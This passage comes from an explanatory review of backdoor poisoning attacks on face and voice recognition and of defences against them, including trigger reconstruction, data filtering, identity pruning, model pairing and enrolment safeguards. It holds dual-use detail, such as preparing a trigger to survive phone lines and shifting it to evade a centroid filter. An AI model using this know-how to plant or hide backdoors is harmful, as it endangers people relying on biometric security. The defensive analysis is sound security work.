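MASTERKEY's trigger is a synthetic voice, so an attacker normally has to play it through a loudspeaker. Guo and colleagues played it in a room and recorded it with a phone at distances from 0.2 to 1 metre. They then used the recordings to attack four poisoned models, in which they had enrolled the same 310 unseen speakers as in the digital test. Most success rates were above 80%, and they did not fall noticeably as distance increased.

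Over these distances, the sound level fell from 79 to 65 decibels. Distance alone would cause the same drop:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.2}\approx14\text{ dB}$$

Room echoes seem to have added little to the sound, and the trigger might work less well in a large hall or against background noise. Guo and colleagues did not test longer distances, arguing that the attacker would have to play the trigger so loudly that it would distort and the victim would probably hear it.

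A telephone line changes a voice more than a metre of air does. It removes high and low frequencies, adds noise and reduces the signal's precision, so a model that learned the trigger from clean recordings may not respond to it over the phone.

Telephone lines distort sound, so Guo and colleagues simulated that distortion on the trigger before adding it to the training data. They added noise, kept only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz and rounded the signal to 6 bits, or 64 levels. During the attack, they played the original trigger and let the telephone line distort it. If the simulation is accurate, the sound that arrives resembles the one used in training.

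Without this preparation, the attack was much less successful over the telephone. With it, Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 80% across all six models, but the next paragraph of their paper gives an average of over 60%, so the exact rate is uncertain. They also give no telephone baseline for the clean models, some of which accepted the trigger in the digital test.

The attacker also has to predict the channel before poisoning the data. Internet calls, for example, can carry a wider range of frequencies than ordinary phone calls and compress speech differently, so a trigger prepared for one may not work on the other.

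Guo and colleagues had no server connected to a telephone network, so they treated the receiving phone as the server and tested their own models rather than a telephone service. They kept the fixed threshold from the digital tests.

The tested voice systems also lacked a liveness check like those used in face recognition. Guo and colleagues cite several methods for detecting speech played through a loudspeaker, which were developed to protect voice assistants. If such a method let through only 20% of the attacker's recordings, about the share that AENet accepted with the square, an 80% success rate would fall to 16%. Testing MASTERKEY with a loudspeaker detector would show whether the detector rejects its recordings about as often as AENet rejected attempts with the square.

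### Fingerprints, irises, veins and gait

Le Roux and colleagues tested only faces, and Guo and colleagues tested only voices. Backdoor research has also targeted person re-identification, but these results can't show whether a trigger would work on an unseen person's fingerprint, iris, palm, veins or gait. The way those systems work suggests where the results might carry over.

Training-data poisoning only affects parts of a system that learn from data. Traditional fingerprint systems compare the positions of points where ridges end or fork, and traditional iris systems use fixed filters, so poisoned data cannot change the comparison itself. Newer systems often use trained feature extractors, and some add a trained liveness check. In these systems, an all-to-one backdoor should work much as it does for faces.

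A master key would again depend on how close together the extractor places different people's embeddings. Irises differ greatly even between identical twins, so a good iris extractor should place those embeddings too far apart for any one to match most people. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the average similarity between strangers' embeddings.

The sensor also limits which physical triggers are possible. Vein scanners usually use near-infrared light, which may not show a pattern printed in ordinary ink. A fingerprint sensor records only what touches it, so a trigger would have to be on the finger. Some gait systems reduce a walking person to an outline, which removes a sticker on a jacket but might preserve the shape of a large bag.

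Even a successful digital attack on one of these traits would therefore leave open whether anybody could present the trigger to the sensor.

### Systems in everyday use

Le Roux and colleagues tested complete systems made of models they had trained themselves. Guo and colleagues named several banks and a telephone company that identify customers by voice, but did not test any of their services. Neither study is evidence that a backdoor exists in a system the public uses.

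Chen, Shen and colleagues tested FIBA on commercial services and devices. Their results suggest that a worn pattern can get through a system whose models the attacker has never seen. But the tests involved no poisoning, so they don't show that anyone could get poisoned data into those products or has already done so.

Investigators would struggle to prove that an intruder had used a backdoor, because face recognition systems sometimes match strangers by mistake and an all-to-one intrusion appears in the records as an ordinary visit by the insider. They would need access to the model to show that the trigger changes its decisions, and a comparable clean model to show that the poisoning is responsible. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that no such attack has taken place.

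## Detecting and preventing these backdoors

An intrusion through a backdoor leaves little evidence, so developers and operators have good reason to look for backdoors before anyone uses them. Most detectors are a poor fit for face and voice recognition because researchers designed them for classifiers. Unnervik and colleagues compared ten earlier detectors and found that only one had been evaluated in open-set recognition. That detector needs clean data and a set of networks known to be clean.

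### Searching for a label that is too easy to reach

One well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label *t*, it searches for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that make the network *F* answer *t* for any clean image *x*:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x \ell\bigl(t,\,F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards patterns that make the network output *t*, and the second keeps the mask small. Making a clean network identify everyone as the same person normally requires changing a large part of the face. If that person is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough, so the defender looks for a label with an unusually small mask.

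Suppose five labels need masks of 100, 95, 110, 105 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 7.4. The last mask is 80 pixels below the median, or about 11 of these units, and the method flags anything beyond two.

A developer who trained a face extractor on 85,000 people and kept the temporary last layer could run this search for every person's label. At one minute per label, the full search would take 59 days on one machine. A customer who downloads the finished extractor can't run it, because they have no labels to search.

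One-to-one backdoors make the search even longer, because the trigger works for only one particular impostor. The defender would have to test every pair of impostor and victim, about 112 million pairs for CASIA-WebFace, a face dataset with 10,575 people.

A defender could instead search for a pattern that makes any two faces match. FIBA shows that such patterns also exist for clean extractors, so finding one would not prove that anyone had poisoned the model. The defender would have to show that the pattern is much smaller than the ones that work on comparable clean models.

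Defences designed for classifiers are better suited to the liveness check, which has two fixed answers, and Le Roux and colleagues recommend them for this. However, the outlier rule in Neural Cleanse can't work with only two labels. The two labels' masks are always equally far from their median, so both score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. The defender would again need clean models for comparison.

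### Inspecting the training data

Activation clustering looks for poisoned samples instead of a trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every sample through it and records the output of a late layer. An algorithm then uses these outputs to divide the samples under each label into two groups. If a speaker has 85 ordinary recordings and 15 with a tone, the 15 should form their own group, which the defender can inspect and delete.

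Guo and colleagues tested this method on their own attack, MASTERKEY, and on the cluster attack by Zhai and colleagues. The table shows the share of poisoned recordings that the method detected.

| Poison rate | Zhai and colleagues' tones | MASTERKEY's synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 28% |
| 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 2% | 100% | 8% |

The tones are easy to separate because they don't resemble speech. MASTERKEY's trigger is a voice close to the average of all speakers, so Guo and colleagues argue that its embeddings are too similar to ordinary ones to separate. The table doesn't show how many clean recordings the method removes by mistake, even where its figures are 100%.

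Activation clustering could also go wrong on a poisoned face dataset, because defenders often treat the smaller of the two clusters as suspicious. In Le Roux and colleagues' main all-to-one attack, the target has 290,000 poisoned images and perhaps 68 genuine ones. Deleting the smaller cluster would remove the genuine photographs and leave the poisoned ones. Counting the images under each name would be a better check for this attack.

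Guo and colleagues propose another filter against MASTERKEY. They run the dataset through a clean speaker model, average all the embeddings and delete every recording whose embedding is too close to that average. They tested this on 50 copies of the trigger mixed with 2,500 ordinary recordings from 50 speakers. With a distance limit of 0.1, the filter removed all 50 copies and no ordinary recordings.

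### Whether an attacker could move the trigger

The test used a trigger at the average, where the filter searches. An attacker who knows about the filter could move the trigger elsewhere. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but the geometry of master keys gives a rough estimate of how much the attacker would lose by moving it.

Suppose every pair of speakers has a similarity of *m*, so that a trigger *e* at the centre has a similarity of √*m* with each speaker *v*<sub>i</sub>. If the attacker turns the trigger away from the centre by an angle β, in a direction unrelated to any of the speakers, the similarity becomes:

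$$\cos(e,v_i)=\sqrt{m}\,\cos\beta$$

How far the attacker has to turn the vector depends on how the filter measures distance, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It describes the filter as using cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), but the experiment uses straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1, a limit of 0.1 corresponds to about 26 degrees with cosine distance and about 6 degrees with straight-line distance.

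With *m* = 0.6, a trigger at the centre has a similarity of 0.775 with every speaker. Turning the trigger by 6 degrees lowers the similarity to 0.771, which still passes a threshold of 0.75. Turning it by 26 degrees lowers the similarity to 0.70, so the trigger no longer matches anyone. The attacker can therefore evade the narrower filter with a trigger that still matches every speaker, but can't do the same with the wider filter.

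The defender can widen the filter until it begins to delete ordinary recordings, which have a similarity of about √*m* with the centre. A trigger just outside this limit has cos β = √*m*, so its similarity with each speaker is:

$$\sqrt{m}\cdot\sqrt{m}=m$$

This is the similarity between any two strangers. In this simplified model, the widest filter that lets ordinary speech through removes all the advantage of a central voice.

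Real speakers differ in their distance from the centre, so a filter this wide would delete recordings of people with very average voices. Marras and colleagues searched for master voices separately for women and men. An attacker could similarly place the trigger at the centre of women's voices, which would be away from the overall average but still close to many women. The defender could respond by calculating separate averages for women and men.

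The estimate applies to a clean model. Training on poisoned data may pull speakers towards a trigger that starts away from the centre, but this can damage the model, as Guo and colleagues' test with a single tone showed.

A check that ignores the trigger's position might be more robust. MASTERKEY puts one synthetic voice under the names of nearly all speakers, whereas a genuine voice should appear under only one. A developer could use a trusted speaker model to look for very similar recordings with many different labels. The attacker could vary the words, but would have to keep the voice much the same. In the test of the filter, the 50 copies lay close together, so this check should find them easily.

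This check would not detect a small square on the face used as a trigger. A clean extractor still tells apart most people with the square, so it would not group their images together.

### Removing the people a network learns first

Le Roux and colleagues propose a defence that works during training. They noticed that a network trained from scratch learns to match faces with the trigger sooner than it learns to recognise ordinary people. They attribute this to a simple pattern being easier to learn than the fine details of a face.

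Their method, Early Identity Pruning, uses this difference in speed. After 500 batches of images, it finds the person whom the network identifies most accurately and deletes all images under that name. It repeats this every 500 batches until it has removed ten people. With batches of 1,024 images, the deletions end after about 5.1 million images, before the network has finished its first pass through the dataset of 5.8 million.

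The defence worked on all five extractors. The attack's success rate was zero after batch 3,000, when the method had deleted at most six people from the dataset. The protected models then performed about as well as a clean model trained normally. Deleting nine innocent people along with the target is a small loss in a dataset of 85,000.

The published algorithm seems to contain a mistake. The text and a comment in the algorithm call for removing the person whom the network predicts best, but the formula selects the minimum accuracy:

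$$\text{printed: }\arg\min_i \mathrm{acc}_i\qquad\text{needed: }\arg\max_i \mathrm{acc}_i$$

A developer who followed the printed formula would delete the people the network recognises least well and would probably keep the poisoned identity.

The corrected version could still rank the wrong identity first if the developer doesn't require a minimum number of images per person. 500 batches contain only about six images of an average person. Someone with a single image could reach 100% accuracy by luck and rank above the poisoned identity. This is unlikely at the start, when the network recognises hardly anyone, but becomes more likely as training continues.

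Early Identity Pruning also depends on the attacker labeling all the poisoned images as one person. Random labels can also produce an all-to-one backdoor, and they spread the poisoned images over the whole dataset. No single person should then stand out as quick to learn, and deleting ten people would remove almost none of the poisoned images. An attacker could also use more than ten targets, each with its own trigger.

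This defence also requires training the model from scratch. Le Roux and colleagues planted their main backdoors by continuing to train clean extractors that already recognised ordinary people well. Such an extractor would recognise many innocent people accurately from the first batch, so a developer who adapts a downloaded model could delete the wrong people from the training data.

### Why a limit on images per person helps

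Le Roux and colleagues also advise developers to use large datasets with many people and to limit the number of images per person. The limit restricts how many images an attacker can poison under one name, and a larger dataset makes those images a smaller share of the total.

With a limit of 500 images per person, one target could account for at most 0.009% of a dataset of 5.8 million. In the experiments with the square, the attack worked at a poison rate of 0.05% but failed at 0.01%. In a dataset of 500,000 images, the same limit would allow 0.1%, which may be enough. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images rather than their number, which the experiments did not establish.

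The limit takes little compute and needs no clean reference model. An attacker can evade it by using random labels, as with Early Identity Pruning, but it is unclear how low the poison rate could then be.

### Comparing the answers of two models

A customer who buys a finished extractor can't inspect its training data but can compare the extractor with another one. Unnervik and colleagues call their version "model pairing". Both extractors process each image, and the system raises an alarm if their outputs for the face disagree.

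Two extractors place the same face at different points, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. Unnervik and colleagues train a single linear layer to translate one model's embedding, *e*<sub>1</sub>, into the space of the other:

$$e_{1\to2}=We_1+c,\qquad \text{alarm if }\cos(e_{1\to2},e_2)<\tau$$

The matrix *W* and the vector *c* are the translator's learned parameters, *e*<sub>2</sub> is the second model's embedding of the same image, and τ is the alarm threshold. Training the translator takes seconds and needs about 13,000 face images, which don't have to show known people.

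In two dimensions, suppose the first model places a person at (1, 0) and the second places the same person at (0, 1). The translator learns to rotate the first model's embeddings by 90 degrees so that they match the second model's. When the person carries the trigger, the first model outputs the victim's embedding, (0.6, 0.8), which the translator turns into (−0.8, 0.6). The clean second model still gives (0, 1). The similarity is now 0.6, below an alarm threshold of 0.9, so the system rejects the image.

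The researchers tested FaceNet models with one-to-one backdoors, 23 of them triggered by a checkerboard and 6 by a small square. They paired these with clean FaceNets, other backdoored FaceNets and an unrelated model called InsightFace. The table shows the share of triggered images that the pairs failed to detect at two alarm thresholds, which cause false alarms on 1% and 5% of clean images.

| Reference model and translated model | Checkerboard missed, 1% false alarms | Checkerboard missed, 5% | Small square missed, 1% | Small square missed, 5% |
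|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet, backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace, backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the pairs missed 22% of triggered images on average. At 5%, they missed far fewer, but a system with 10,000 visits a day would stop about 500 genuine users daily. At 0.1%, the pairs missed between 14% and 91% of triggered images.

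The last row shows that model pairing can work without a model known to be clean, contrary to an objection by Le Roux and colleagues, as long as the two models have different backdoors. But the operator can't tell from the alarm which model is at fault, and needs a trusted model to find out.

Two models with the same backdoor are a greater danger because they may agree on the wrong answer. An attacker could cause this without compromising both suppliers, if both trained on the same poisoned public dataset. Choosing a second model with a different design and training data reduces this risk, but may also weaken detection. In the table, detection was weaker with InsightFace than with another FaceNet, probably because less similar models also disagree more about ordinary faces.

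Unnervik and colleagues tested their method only on one-to-one backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that it would also work on all-to-one backdoors. This is plausible for the small square, which would move a face to the common spot in the poisoned model but have little effect in a clean one. The system could even catch the insider at enrolment.

Triggers that also work on clean extractors, such as a FIBA mask, would be harder to detect because both models might respond to them in the same way. Pairing would also miss the master key that Guo, Tondi and Barni planted in the comparison layers of a Siamese network, because that backdoor leaves the embeddings unchanged.

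### Inspecting a model's weights

*Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) examines a model's weights instead of its outputs. Many suppliers publish the design of their network and name the public dataset they used, so a defender can train several clean networks the same way and check whether the supplier's weights fall within the normal range.

Unnervik trained 30 clean FaceNets and 22 with one-to-one backdoors, which differed in the trigger or its position on the face. He used 18 of the clean networks to learn what normal weights look like. The layer that produces the embedding contains 1,792 lists of 512 weights, and he reduced each list to 76 numbers while keeping 95% of the variation. He then fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these numbers and calculated how probable each new network's weights were under that mixture.

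The 12 remaining clean networks all scored as more probable than the backdoored ones, so a suitable threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms among 12 clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level.

The set-up also favoured the detector. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and Unnervik retrained only the embedding layer and a small one next to it. The detector therefore examined a layer that he knew had changed. He acknowledges that a real defender would not know which layer to examine.

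The networks' shared starting weights may matter even more. The best description used 1,792 bell-shaped distributions, one for each list of weights, which suggests that each distribution matched the same list in every network. Networks that start from different random weights arrange their features differently, so a clean model from another supplier might look abnormal.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Unnervik trained 193 clean networks for a second experiment, in which more layers could change. A developer who has the resources to do that may prefer to train a model on trusted data and use it instead.

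### Detecting a trigger while the system is in use

*STEP*, by Wang and colleagues, is a detector that needs only the system's answers, so it would suit companies that rent voice recognition from a supplier. It makes several altered versions of each recording and checks whether the answer changes.

The detector alters a recording and checks whether the system still recognises the speaker. Mild alterations should not affect recognition of a genuine speaker, but overlaying enough extra sound should prevent it. A trigger can behave abnormally in either test, because a strong tone may still work under heavy interference and a delicate trigger may fail after a mild change. The detector learns the normal pattern from clean recordings, so it needs no examples of an attack.

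Across seven attacks, STEP had an average equal error rate of 4.54%. In a test of open-set speaker verification with Zhai and colleagues' cluster attack, its equal error rate was 1.2%, and it ranked a recording with the trigger as more suspicious than a clean one in 99.8% of comparisons.

That attack is a fairly easy test, because a tone stays distinct when someone talks over it. MASTERKEY's trigger is itself a voice, and interference that hides a genuine speaker would probably hide the trigger too. The open-set result therefore doesn't show that STEP would detect a synthetic master voice.

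Another recent defence, *SpeechGuard* (2026), covers backdoors in speech recognition systems, which identify words. It describes a gap in defences for those systems too, but its method does not address speaker identity.

### Retraining or pruning a suspect model

Researchers have tried to remove backdoors from classifiers by training the network further on clean data or by deleting units that respond to the trigger. None of the open-set studies described here appears to have tested either method on a face or voice extractor, and the indirect evidence on whether they would work is mixed.

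Unnervik took two face networks trained on clean data, continued training them on poisoned images and measured which weights changed. The changes were mostly in layers near the output, so retraining only those layers might be enough to remove the backdoor. But the experiment used a small closed-set dataset, and a backdoor present from the start of training may also affect earlier layers.

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure of very low poison rates to the network forgetting the trigger when too few batches contain it. If they are right, training on clean data alone should weaken the backdoor. But Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network still responded to the trigger after they retrained its final layers, although retraining the whole network might have weakened the response more.

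Retraining also requires clean images of many people. A customer with photographs of only a few hundred employees could damage the extractor while trying to repair it, as Voth and colleagues' results with small training sets suggest.

Pruning may also work poorly against triggers that resemble a face or voice. A defender deletes units that stay inactive on clean images, assuming they serve only the trigger, but these triggers may use the same units as ordinary recognition. Unnervik suggests that a picture of a flower tattoo was an easier trigger than a checkerboard because the network could detect it with features it already used for faces. Deleting those features would also harm ordinary recognition.

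Patterns such as the wave make many pairs match even on clean extractors, so a fair test of any repair would compare the repaired extractor's success rate with a clean extractor's instead of expecting it to be zero.

The Siamese face network is an exception, because replacing its comparison layers with cosine similarity removes the backdoor.

### Safeguards at enrolment and verification

An operator can also make a backdoor less useful without finding it. The best place to stop an all-to-one attack is enrolment, because the insider has to carry the trigger there. Staff can ask new users to remove glasses, stickers and masks. They may still miss make-up or a small pattern, so the system should also compare the new image with an earlier photograph, such as the one on a passport chip.

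An insider who carries the trigger should fail this comparison. The comparison would also make FIBA and UniID harder to use, since both rely on a disguised face at enrolment. It does nothing against master keys or victim-specific triggers, because the victims of those attacks enrol normally.

Limiting the total number of attempts across accounts mainly hinders attackers who have to guess, as in Zhai and colleagues' attack using tones. It does little against a master key that usually works on the first attempt.

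Liveness checks are most useful against attackers who play a recording or show a photograph. They are less reliable against a living person who carries a trigger, since AENet accepted most faces with the wave. The check may also contain a backdoor, so buying it from the same supplier as the extractor gives that supplier control over both.

Asking callers to say a phrase chosen on the spot stops attacks that play a fixed recording. An attacker who can quickly generate speech in MASTERKEY's synthetic voice might still pass, because that trigger depends little on the words spoken.

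A second factor, such as a card or a code sent to a phone, protects ordinary users much better because the attacker has to steal it as well as match the victim's face or voice. An insider, however, can lend the card or pass on the code.

| Safeguard | Victim-specific trigger | Master key | All-to-one trigger with an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised enrolment and comparison with an earlier photograph | No effect | No effect | Strong |
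| Limit on attempts | Useful if the attacker has to guess | Weak | Weak |
| Liveness check | Useful against recordings | Useful against recordings | Depends on the trigger |
| New phrase for each call | Stops fixed recordings | Stops fixed recordings | Stops shared recordings |
| Second factor | Strong | Strong | Weak, because the insider can share it |

The ratings in the table are based on how the attacks work, but most of these combinations still need testing. A bank whose customers enrol in the normal way gains most from a second factor. An employer who controls access to a building should pay more attention to enrolment.

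### Standards and law

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats backdoor poisoning as a separate class of attack. The countermeasures it lists include cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models. The taxonomy is guidance and creates no legal duties.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data or pretrained components. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular detector.

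Many of the systems discussed here may fall outside this rule. Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, but exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. That heading therefore covers a camera system that picks faces out of a crowd, but generally not a bank's voice check.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).
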